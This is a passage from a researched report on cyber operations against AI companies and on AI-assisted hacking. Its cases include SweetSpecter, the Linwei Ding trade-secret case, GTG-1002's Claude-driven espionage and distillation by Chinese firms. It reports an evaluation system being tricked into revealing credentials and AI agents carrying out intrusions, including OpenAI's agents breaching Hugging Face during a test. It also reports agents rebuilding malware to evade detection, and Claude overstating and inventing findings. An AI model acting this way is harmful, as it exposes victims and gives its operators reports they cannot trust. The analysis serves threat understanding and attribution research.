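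When a hacker uses an open-weight model, the requests go only to the machine running the model. The model's maker never receives them, has no account to close, and can't withdraw the model because the hacker has a copy of the weights.

UNC6508 could have run the same model on its own machines, and AI providers would have seen just as little. Using the victim's cloud gives the group free access to computing power, which can be expensive for AI. It might also let the group sort through stolen documents where they are stored and send back only the interesting ones, although this is speculation.

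The hacker's victim may notice, because a large model needs powerful chips and renting them shows up on the cloud bill. Ticong points out that this safeguard is weaker at research institutions, which already use so much computing power that one more AI workload may not look strange. The cloud provider knows that the customer has rented the machines but would not normally read what someone types into a model running on them.

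Even when a victim notices that computing power has been stolen, the theft is poor evidence of who did it. In April 2026 another attacker used an exposed access token from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to rent high-performance AI chips at a victim's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes hijackings of cloud and AI accounts that cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent bills, and demand for the credentials in underground markets. If a university finds an unfamiliar model on its servers, the intruder is probably more likely to be a criminal than a spy.

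Google presumably had better reasons than that for suspecting UNC6508. Still, the link between these models and the Chinese government depends on UNC6508 having installed them, which Google only suspects, and on UNC6508 working for China, which outsiders have to infer mostly from a list of search terms.

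## Attacks on AI companies themselves: the public record

UNC6508 looked for AI research at medical institutions. There is less public evidence of Chinese attacks on the companies that build AI models, and most of it comes from two cases. In 2024 a suspected Chinese group sent malicious emails to OpenAI's staff, but the attack failed. In 2022 and 2023 a Google engineer copied confidential files while pursuing business ventures in China. A judge ruled that prosecutors had not proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government.

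### The emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 a group that security researchers call SweetSpecter emailed a small number of OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the emails had an attachment called "some problems.zip". Opening the file inside would have displayed a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan that lets an attacker run commands on a computer, take screenshots and copy files.

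OpenAI learned of the emails from an unnamed "credible source". Its security team then contacted the employees and found that existing filters had kept the messages out of their work inboxes. The group had also written to some employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally protect. OpenAI says the attempts to compromise its employees' accounts failed, but does not say separately what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts.

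While investigating the phishing campaign, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. Their users asked about known software flaws and ways to attack a carmaker's systems. They also asked which subjects would interest government employees and which attachment names would get past filters. OpenAI says SweetSpecter was also phishing governments around the world at the time. Researchers had previously linked the group, which emerged in 2023, mostly to attacks on political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

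### How firm the link to China is

The email security company Proofpoint described a SugarGh0st campaign from the same month. It seemed to target fewer than ten people, all with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. This was very probably the campaign OpenAI reported, since OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. Proofpoint may also have been the "credible source". The two accounts therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

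The senders wanted to reach "technical personnel" and showed interest in a specific piece of software. Proofpoint thinks they were probably after non-public information about generative AI. That seems reasonable. The group wrote to fewer than ten people, so it presumably chose them with some care, and someone who wanted customers' data would have less reason to ask for engineers. But the group never got in, so nobody saw what it would have taken.

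Decent evidence links the campaign to earlier ones. The new control server's domain had briefly shared an internet address with a domain from SweetSpecter's previous activity, and all the infrastructure Proofpoint identified was on one hosting network. The malicious shortcut file was nearly identical to files that Cisco Talos, another security research team, had analysed in 2023. Those files were publicly available, so a different group could have copied them. SugarGh0st itself is less likely to have been copied, because it had a new version number and fewer commands than before, which suggests that someone was still developing it.

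The evidence linking the campaigns to China is mainly linguistic. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an older trojan that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use. Cisco Talos found signs that the operators used Chinese, and Proofpoint found the same signs in earlier campaigns. Proofpoint said it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution and could not link the campaigns to a specific state objective with high confidence.

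Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 that the US government was working to limit Chinese access to generative AI. However, Proofpoint's list of indicators shows that it first observed the new malware and control server the same day. The group must have prepared beforehand, so the Reuters report can hardly have prompted the campaign. The group might have been reacting to the policy rather than the article, but the timing adds very little evidence.

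OpenAI calls SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary" and again relies on a credible source to judge that the ChatGPT accounts probably belonged to the group. Neither company names a ministry, a contractor or a person. The operators were probably Chinese speakers and quite possibly in China, but it is unclear whether they worked for the state.

### What Linwei Ding copied from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on its supercomputing data centres. From the spring of 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. He continued for about a year. Converting the notes to PDFs probably made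 it harder for Google's monitoring to recognise the files.

Ding used the access that came with his job, so his case is not an intrusion in the usual sense, and CrowdStrike's 58% would not include it. A filter for malicious emails or an alarm for logins from unfamiliar addresses would have been no use against him.

The stolen material concerned the machines that train and run AI models. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), its systems based on graphics processors, and a network card for fast communication inside its supercomputers. Ding also took information about the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but the list does not mention model weights.

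For a Chinese start-up, this could have been more useful than model weights. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have strong reasons to design their own chips and get more out of the ones they have. But a company that obtains a chip design still needs a factory that can make the chip.

Published figures for the size of the theft differ a lot. Courthouse News reported that the government told the court Ding had transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, whereas the Justice Department refers to "more than two thousand pages" containing trade secrets. The smaller figure probably excludes confidential documents that prosecutors did not treat as trade secrets.

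Around June 2022, while he was copying the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of an early-stage company in China. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names the company as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. According to the Justice Department, he pitched investors on an AI supercomputer that would copy and adapt Google's. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

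Google detected the theft, reported it and testified at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But it seems to have noticed the theft only in late 2023, months after the uploads had ended. Most AI companies have less experience of guarding secrets than Google, so they may do no better at detecting a similar theft.

### Why the espionage convictions did not stand

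Prosecutors divided the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of trade secret theft and one count of economic espionage for each. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

A charge of trade secret theft requires no connection to a foreign state. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but not that the government asked for the secrets. Before the trial, Ding argued that he could not be charged with economic espionage because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law does not require government sponsorship, Courthouse News reported.

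So even a conviction for economic espionage would not have shown that the theft was state-sponsored. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict obscures this by quoting an FBI official who said that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government", which the jury did not have to decide.

The evidence linking Ding to the Chinese government dated mostly from the autumn of 2023. He applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote in his application that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also said he intended to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. But he had finished uploading the files by about April, and the offence required intent at the time of the theft.

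At a hearing before the ruling, prosecutors tried to close this gap by arguing that Ding could have conceived the plan to work with state entities as early as May 2022, and that his download of the files in December 2023 continued the same crime. Chhabria replied that it was hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. He also told the prosecutors that they had never argued to the jury that the December download was itself a theft of trade secrets.

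On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and kept the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that nothing indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. He concluded that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported that in June Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

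This distinction matters even in China, where the government has made AI a national priority and buys from private companies. Ding knew about the policy, because he cited it in presentations to investors. But if these facts were enough to establish economic espionage, almost any theft for the benefit of a Chinese AI company would qualify, and prosecutors would hardly need to prove anything about the government. The distinction also matters to defenders, because an intelligence service and an ambitious employee have very different resources.

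The acquittal leaves open whether the Chinese state had an interest in Ding's work, because prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than any security company applies. Nobody has tested the attribution of the SweetSpecter emails against that standard, and on the published evidence it would probably do worse than the case against Ding.

### The sentence and the sanctions

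*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The maximum was ten years for each of the seven counts. The short sentence is consistent with the acquittal ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

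By October, Ding was appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that one Beijing venture capital firm, MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed funding in exchange for a stake. The State Department acted under a law against serious theft of American trade secrets, so the sanctions are not evidence that the Chinese government took part. Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

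### About thirty AI companies in four days

A Russian-speaking criminal group with no apparent connection to China carried out the broadest attack on AI companies in the public record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the group. Anthropic calls it GTG-50020, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people it has caught abusing AI.

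The group had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then targeted the AI industry, tricking the automated system that one AI vendor used for evaluations into revealing its credentials. These included API keys for several providers' models, which the group used to run further attacks at the vendor's expense.

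Next, the group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using similar techniques against each. Its stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Anthropic says that the group never compromised the company's systems and that the stolen keys belonged to customers.

The failure applies to the unreleased model. Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty companies lost keys or other data, so some of them may have been breached. The group also seems to have wanted to use the model rather than take its weights.

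An analyst who saw only the victims and the goal might well have suspected China, because the attacker was interested in a leading American model, went through suppliers to reach it and could attack many companies at once. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI now does much of the work that once required a skilled team. In this case Anthropic had better evidence than most investigators, since it could presumably read the instructions that the group gave to Claude.

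The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also shows the risk of attributing an attack too quickly. Nobody knew who was responsible until OpenAI announced days later that its own AI agents had done it during a test. Anyone who had blamed a foreign government before then would have been wrong about both the country and whether the intruder was human.

### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

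The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No government or leading AI company seems to have confirmed one since.

This depends somewhat on what counts as theft and whose weights they are. The extortionists who stole the healthcare organisation's proprietary AI model may well have obtained its weights, although that model was presumably nothing like a leading laboratory's. Weights have also leaked without an intrusion. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

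On attacks by states, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that during 2025 it had not observed any direct attacks on frontier models (the most capable ones) by the advanced persistent threat groups it tracks. This is useful evidence because Google develops such models, runs a large cloud service and investigates break-ins at other companies through Mandiant.

But the statement is narrow. A phishing email to an engineer might not count as a direct attack on a model, even if the sender wanted the model's weights. Google also cannot see most of what happens inside its competitors' networks, and its statement leaves out attackers it had not detected or had not yet linked to a known group. UNC6508 was collecting emails about AI in 2025, but its known victims were medical institutions, so its activity doesn't contradict what Google wrote.

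Google Threat Intelligence Group saw frequent attempts by private companies and researchers to copy Google's models by distillation. Distillation requires no break-in, which may partly explain why so few intrusions are publicly known. This explanation is less convincing for an intelligence service, which might want the complete model so it could run it secretly and without restrictions.

By September 2026 Google was reporting growing interest in proprietary AI research among state-backed groups such as UNC6508. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because a group can search for AI research in many places without attacking a frontier model. The change of emphasis suggests that the threat is growing, but growing interest alone is not evidence of successful theft.

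### How much the silence is worth

The absence of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring, because there are good reasons to doubt that companies usually notice thefts or announce the ones they notice.

A company may never learn that its model weights were stolen if the only trace is a log entry that it deletes after 90 days. Someone who copies weights with a valid account leaves the original files in place, and the model keeps working normally. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, and Microsoft never found out for certain how it lost a signing key. Ding copied files for about a year at a company that was developing its own security products.

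A company that does notice an intrusion may have no duty to tell the public. American breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data, which does not include model weights. Publicly traded companies must disclose cyber incidents that are material to investors, but private companies generally need not. Disclosure could also embarrass the company, alarm its customers and invite regulation.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That may have been reasonable, but the public learned of the intrusion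 only because somebody told a newspaper more than a year later.

The cases that companies have announced themselves are also unrepresentative. OpenAI disclosed the SweetSpecter emails and Anthropic disclosed the attempt to reach its unreleased model, and both could report that their defences had held. The successful theft from Google became public through a criminal prosecution, which prosecutors could bring because the thief, unlike an intelligence officer in Shanghai, lived in the United States.

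The absence of a public report is strong evidence against a theft only if the theft would probably have become public. Suppose that, before looking at the public record, someone thought there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen a leading company's weights. If such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, the absence of any report should lower the estimate to about 4%. If the chance were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth for a theft by a careful intelligence service.

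The silence is better evidence against theft by criminals, who often need publicity. An extortionist has to contact the victim and threaten to publish, and a thief who wants to sell weights has to advertise them. The silence is also some evidence against theft by a Chinese company for commercial use, because outsiders could test a model the company released and might notice that it closely resembled an American one. Outsiders could not test a stolen model that an intelligence service ran on its own machines.

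## GTG-1002 and GTG-10007: Chinese operators identified through their use of Claude

GTG-50020 used Claude to attack about thirty AI companies, so Anthropic could tell what the group was after. An AI company's records of its users' requests are a fairly new kind of evidence. They may include a hacker's list of targets, the stolen data and clues to the hacker's identity.

Two of the groups Anthropic has described from such records appear to be Chinese. Anthropic calls the first, GTG-1002, state-sponsored. The second, GTG-10007, included two undergraduates, and it is unclear who they were working for, if anyone.

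### GTG-1002's thirty targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. It targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The company did not name the victims or say whether any of the technology companies developed AI.

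Some coverage did not distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

The group worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. A person chose a target, and software the group had built then gave Claude tasks such as mapping the target's network, looking for flaws, testing stolen passwords and sorting the data it found. At one technology company, Claude searched databases for proprietary information and ranked the results by their value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the main decisions, such as whether to exploit a flaw and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

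### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its two timed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and so do the longest, the operator accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the total time, so the overall estimate presumably includes other human supervision.

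Neither figure seems to include the work of building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed them down.

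The first version of Anthropic's announcement gave Claude's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second", a rate at least several hundred times lower.

### Objections from security researchers

Critics most often complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, an organisation could not tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked it too.

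The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted Anthropic's report with one the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about UTA0388, a group it believed to be linked to China. Volexity had included indicators. Unlike Anthropic, it had started from the attacks and inferred from their pace, variety and occasional nonsensical decisions that the hackers were using AI.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In written testimony to Congress from 17 December 2025, he said the recipients included other leading AI developers (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

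This is a partial answer. It helps the companies that received the indicators, but not a chemical manufacturer without a sharing agreement with Anthropic, and it doesn't let outsiders check the findings. However, the group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, so a list of its tools would have produced many false alarms. Its server addresses would probably have been more useful.

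Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. The 80 to 90% figure doesn't show the difference, because an ordinary network scanner also does nearly all of the scanning by itself.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta was publishing open models at the time, so it had an interest too. Anthropic's interest also shows in Graham's testimony, where he used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. These interests are a reason to want more evidence, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

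### The case for a Chinese state link

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but did not publish its evidence. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted the aims of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). He said the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

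The overlaps could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't assess them without knowing what overlapped. The holiday is a better clue than the working hours, since other places in China's time zone don't share all its holidays. CyberScoop doesn't say which holiday it was. The targets, as Anthropic describes them, would interest almost any large intelligence service.

Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions. That suggests a larger organisation, although criminals also sell access to one another.

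In Congress, Graham described the group as sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party and cited "technical evidence" for the link. The Party controls the Chinese state, so the difference may only be in wording. Neither description identifies the ministry or contractor responsible.

Some researchers doubted that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, pointed out that they could have built something in-house, whereas a company like Anthropic was likely to notice them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen in order to send Washington a message.

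A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the hackers expected not to be caught for a while. Other suspected Chinese groups have also used American models, so the use of one is weak evidence against a Chinese link. SweetSpecter used ChatGPT, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that APT27 had used Gemini to help write software.

Anthropic may well be right about GTG-1002, since it has seen evidence that it hasn't published. But outsiders have to take more on trust here than with BRICKSTORM, which several organisations investigated.

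### Two students in Changsha

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

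Anthropic does not explain how it learned this. The student probably discussed the job interview with Claude or left application documents among the files Claude was using.

The group ran several projects at once. In one, it looked for unknown flaws in a major security product and found several, which it confirmed in its own laboratory. In another, it examined network appliances and found more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in one month. It also tried to exploit such appliances at government organisations in various countries. The group tested its exploits on its own copies of the products, so any result Claude had invented would have failed.

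Thirteen AI agents collected public material on a schedule, including from American military and government websites. Other software summarised and scored this material in the style of an intelligence report, then delivered the digests to a portal. The digests were presumably meant for someone to read, possibly the group itself.

GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations in fields including education, retail, energy and government. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It got into a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia.

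Yet Anthropic reports that the group's hands-on efforts were "exclusively" against victims in China, which seems to conflict with the South-East Asian records. The most likely explanation is that the group used automated software to steal those records and that its operators were closely involved only in the Chinese intrusions.

### Who GTG-10007 was working for

The Chinese victims are hard to explain if an intelligence service directed the group. The MSS has little obvious use for a Chinese retailer's systems, and the police can usually demand data from a Chinese company without breaking in. The group's reconnaissance of foreign governments and its interest in American military doctrine fit state tasking much better.

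Contracting would explain the mixture more easily. In *Not Out of Control*, a study for the think tank Interface, Herpig (2026) argues that Beijing controls its security bureaus but spreads tasking across the provinces and contracts out part of the work. He thinks the central government tolerates the resulting looseness so that it can operate at scale. A contractor in Hunan could have done some of its work for a provincial customer and chosen the rest itself, as i-Soon allegedly did.

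DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* describes another precedent. Leaked documents show that Knownsec, a commercial Chinese security company, kept large datasets on targets in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, India and several Western countries. Its clients included police bureaus and defence research institutes. A private group in China might therefore collect information on foreign governments because it expects to sell it.

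The vulnerabilities the students discovered could also have ended up with an intelligence service even if nobody had asked for them. According to Herpig, Chinese rules require people to report newly found flaws to the state, which stockpiles them for selective use and also buys exploits.

They might also have been training. Two undergraduates, one of them looking for a job in offensive hacking, had good reason to practise, and Chinese companies would have been convenient targets. But they didn't need to copy a company's student records in bulk to practise. Copying those records suggests they were hacking for their own profit, since fraudsters will pay for personal data, though fraudsters would have little use for digests of American military doctrine.

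GTG-10007 looks most like a small contractor, or a group hoping to become one, that also commits some theft. This is a guess based on its pattern of targets. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't call the group state-sponsored.

Anthropic's numbering may hint that it classifies GTG-10007 with state groups. Both Chinese groups have numbers starting with 1, and a Russian espionage group has one starting with 2, while the criminals and hacktivists in the September report, including Russian speakers, have numbers starting with 5. Even if Anthropic does group them this way, an order or an invoice would be much better evidence. Anthropic has published nothing about the students comparable to the instructions that an MSS officer allegedly sent Xu Zewei.

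### What an AI company's records add

A security company usually starts from one victim's network and has to work out who else the intruder attacked. Anthropic could see all of GTG-1002's roughly thirty targets, including the many where the attack failed. Some of those organisations may have learned of the attack only when Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic also detected the campaign quickly. Graham testified that it took less than two weeks from the first confirmed offensive activity, whereas the BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for more than a year on average. GTG-1002 was somewhat easier to detect, however, because it was sending thousands of requests to Anthropic itself, while the BRICKSTORM group went to great lengths to hide.

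The records can show intent more directly than a victim's logs, because a hacker who wants a model's help has to explain what to look for. GTG-50020 said it wanted an unreleased version of Claude, whereas Google had to infer UNC6508's interests from a list of search terms.

They also cover preparations that never touch a victim's network. Google saw APT27 use Gemini to develop software for managing a fleet of devices. The software had settings for routers and mobile hotspots and a limit of three hops between them. A commercial VPN typically uses one hop, so Google concluded that the software was probably for an obfuscation network. Investigators normally see only the far end of such a network, when a connection from a home router appears in a log.

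Language is probably a better clue in these records than in malware, although a careful operator could still fake it. Programmers can copy code that contains Chinese text, but someone who works with a model for weeks will tend to write in whatever language is easiest.

### What the records miss

Part of the evidence was Claude's own account of its work, which was unreliable. If Claude told the operators that a password had worked when it hadn't, the record would include an intrusion that never happened, so Anthropic had to validate the successful intrusions separately.

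An AI company also sees only the use of its own models. In June 2026, researchers tracing the servers behind a hacking tool called TencShell found an open directory belonging to an active campaign. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), published by the security company Hunt.io, describes the directory's contents, which included victims' source code, exploit scripts and the hackers' logs. The operators had used Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, against government and financial systems in four countries. Anthropic's records alone would have covered only part of this campaign, while the exposed server, a traditional source of evidence, showed the use of both models.

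The link to China is weaker in that case. TencShell derives from an open-source program, and the researchers who first documented it said only that they suspected a link to China.

A model's developer has no record of its use when hackers run it on their own machines or on a victim's, as Google suspects UNC6508 did.

### Whether AI makes attribution harder

GTG-10007 illustrates Anthropic's warning that an operation's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it. An analyst who saw nothing but the dozen possible zero-days in a month and the attacks on governments around the world would probably have suspected a well-funded military unit rather than undergraduates. Similarly, a hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks that Anthropic says would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

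But sophistication was never very strong evidence, because it could suggest that a state was involved but not which one, and contractors had already blurred the line between state and private hackers. Shared malware has been a more important clue, but AI may weaken it too. According to Lawfare, the group SilkParasite is creating more families of malware, partly to make attribution harder. The security company Bitdefender has exposed several of them, which would once have set the group back considerably, but Lawfare expects it to recover fairly quickly because it now develops malware with AI.

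The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 automated this process. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did, so a file hash from one victim would soon be useless for detecting the malware at the next. The group still sought Ukrainian military secrets, and Anthropic found its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. That attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group.

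Stolen API keys are a more direct problem for AI companies because they let hackers act under a customer's name, which Anthropic calls "cover". GTG-50029 operated for a month using only stolen keys, and criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. Google reports that hackers also get anonymous access through intermediaries and by automatically registering one account after another.

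What a user writes can still reveal something about them when a stolen key hides who is paying. Anthropic could still tell that GTG-50029 was a single French speaker with an interest in European politics. A stolen key would be a bigger problem for an investigation that relied on account details, because those could point to an innocent company.

Operators also continued to expose themselves through carelessness. A French-speaking criminal in the ShinyHunters cases, who used the name "frkoo", exposed the address of one of their own servers and the access tokens for several messaging bots. The operators in the Hunt.io case left their directory open to the internet. The Changsha students had an advanced system for finding vulnerabilities, yet they let an American company learn about their studies and job applications.

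AI might create new opportunities for such mistakes. Claude wrote detailed notes for GTG-1002 on the systems it had mapped and the passwords it had stolen, so that the operators could resume work later. GTG-10007 kept a similar memory of its targets and standing instructions. An investigator who seized a server holding these records could find a fuller account of the campaign than most human hackers would write.

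These cases leave out hackers who use AI carefully. So far, though, AI seems to have made it harder to link intrusions to each other by the tools used, and to guess who is behind an intrusion from its quality. There is less evidence that AI protects operators from their own mistakes.

### Models whose makers don't report misuse

Kang Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, is more pessimistic. In *Dark models* (2026), Lee argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind the models do not report criminal misuse.

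In July 2026 up to eight AI agents working together mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that described the attack, could not determine which model the hackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a culprit. In August the Taiwanese company TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

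Lee is right that investigators lose a useful source when hackers leave Claude or ChatGPT. But if the hackers run an open-weight model themselves, the model's maker would have nothing to report, even if it wanted to cooperate. This is equally true of American open models. Reporting by Chinese companies would help only with models that they host, and the Chinese government could probably get those records much more easily than a foreign investigator could.

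Losing those records also leaves investigators no worse off than they were before hackers used AI. TeamT5 could still attribute the attacks it saw to state-affiliated groups, and knew which models they were using. In another case that Lee discusses, American authorities identified a contractor group, QTFY, that had built its scanning platform years before AI agents could do such work. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the MSS and the People's Liberation Army. Anthropic has not publicly named an employer or a customer for either GTG-1002 or GTG-10007.

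CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in February that the American government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods. Graham asked Congress for stronger channels for AI companies and the government to share signs of misuse. That would help with hackers who use American models, but it may also encourage the more careful ones to switch to other models. If they do, the published cases will increasingly involve hackers who didn't mind being watched or didn't consider it, and the number of Chinese groups caught using Claude will be a poor measure of how many use AI.

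## Distillation: the US accusation against six Chinese AI companies

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on an industrial scale, meaning that they had trained competing models on the outputs of Claude and other leading American models. The agencies did not allege that the companies had stolen model weights, although some of the methods that the agencies and Anthropic describe come close to hacking.

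### How a model learns from another model's answers

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). A company that wants a better programming model might collect 100,000 programming problems, send them to the teacher through its API and save the answers. It would run the code, discard answers that don't work, and train its own model to predict the rest piece by piece, adjusting the model's weights whenever a prediction was wrong.

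The original method, from 2015, gave the student more to learn from. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 95% to "Canberra" and 4% to "Sydney", and the student would learn to match all of these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers don't get enough information for this. They see only "Canberra", so the student has to learn from the text alone.

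The student can still learn a lot without having the teacher's weights or even the same design, because many different sets of weights produce similar answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* points out that how much the student learns depends partly on how many answers the distiller can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

The most valuable answers include the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A student model can learn a method from this reasoning but very little from the final answer alone. Companies with reasoning models therefore usually hide the full reasoning from users, and distillers put a lot of effort into extracting it.

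A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The teacher can write the problems and grade the attempts.

### Why distillation is not an intrusion

A distiller sends questions to a model and receives answers, as any customer does. It doesn't enter the AI company's network or copy the model's weights. But it breaks the terms of use, which forbid customers to train competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company has to disguise itself to become a customer.

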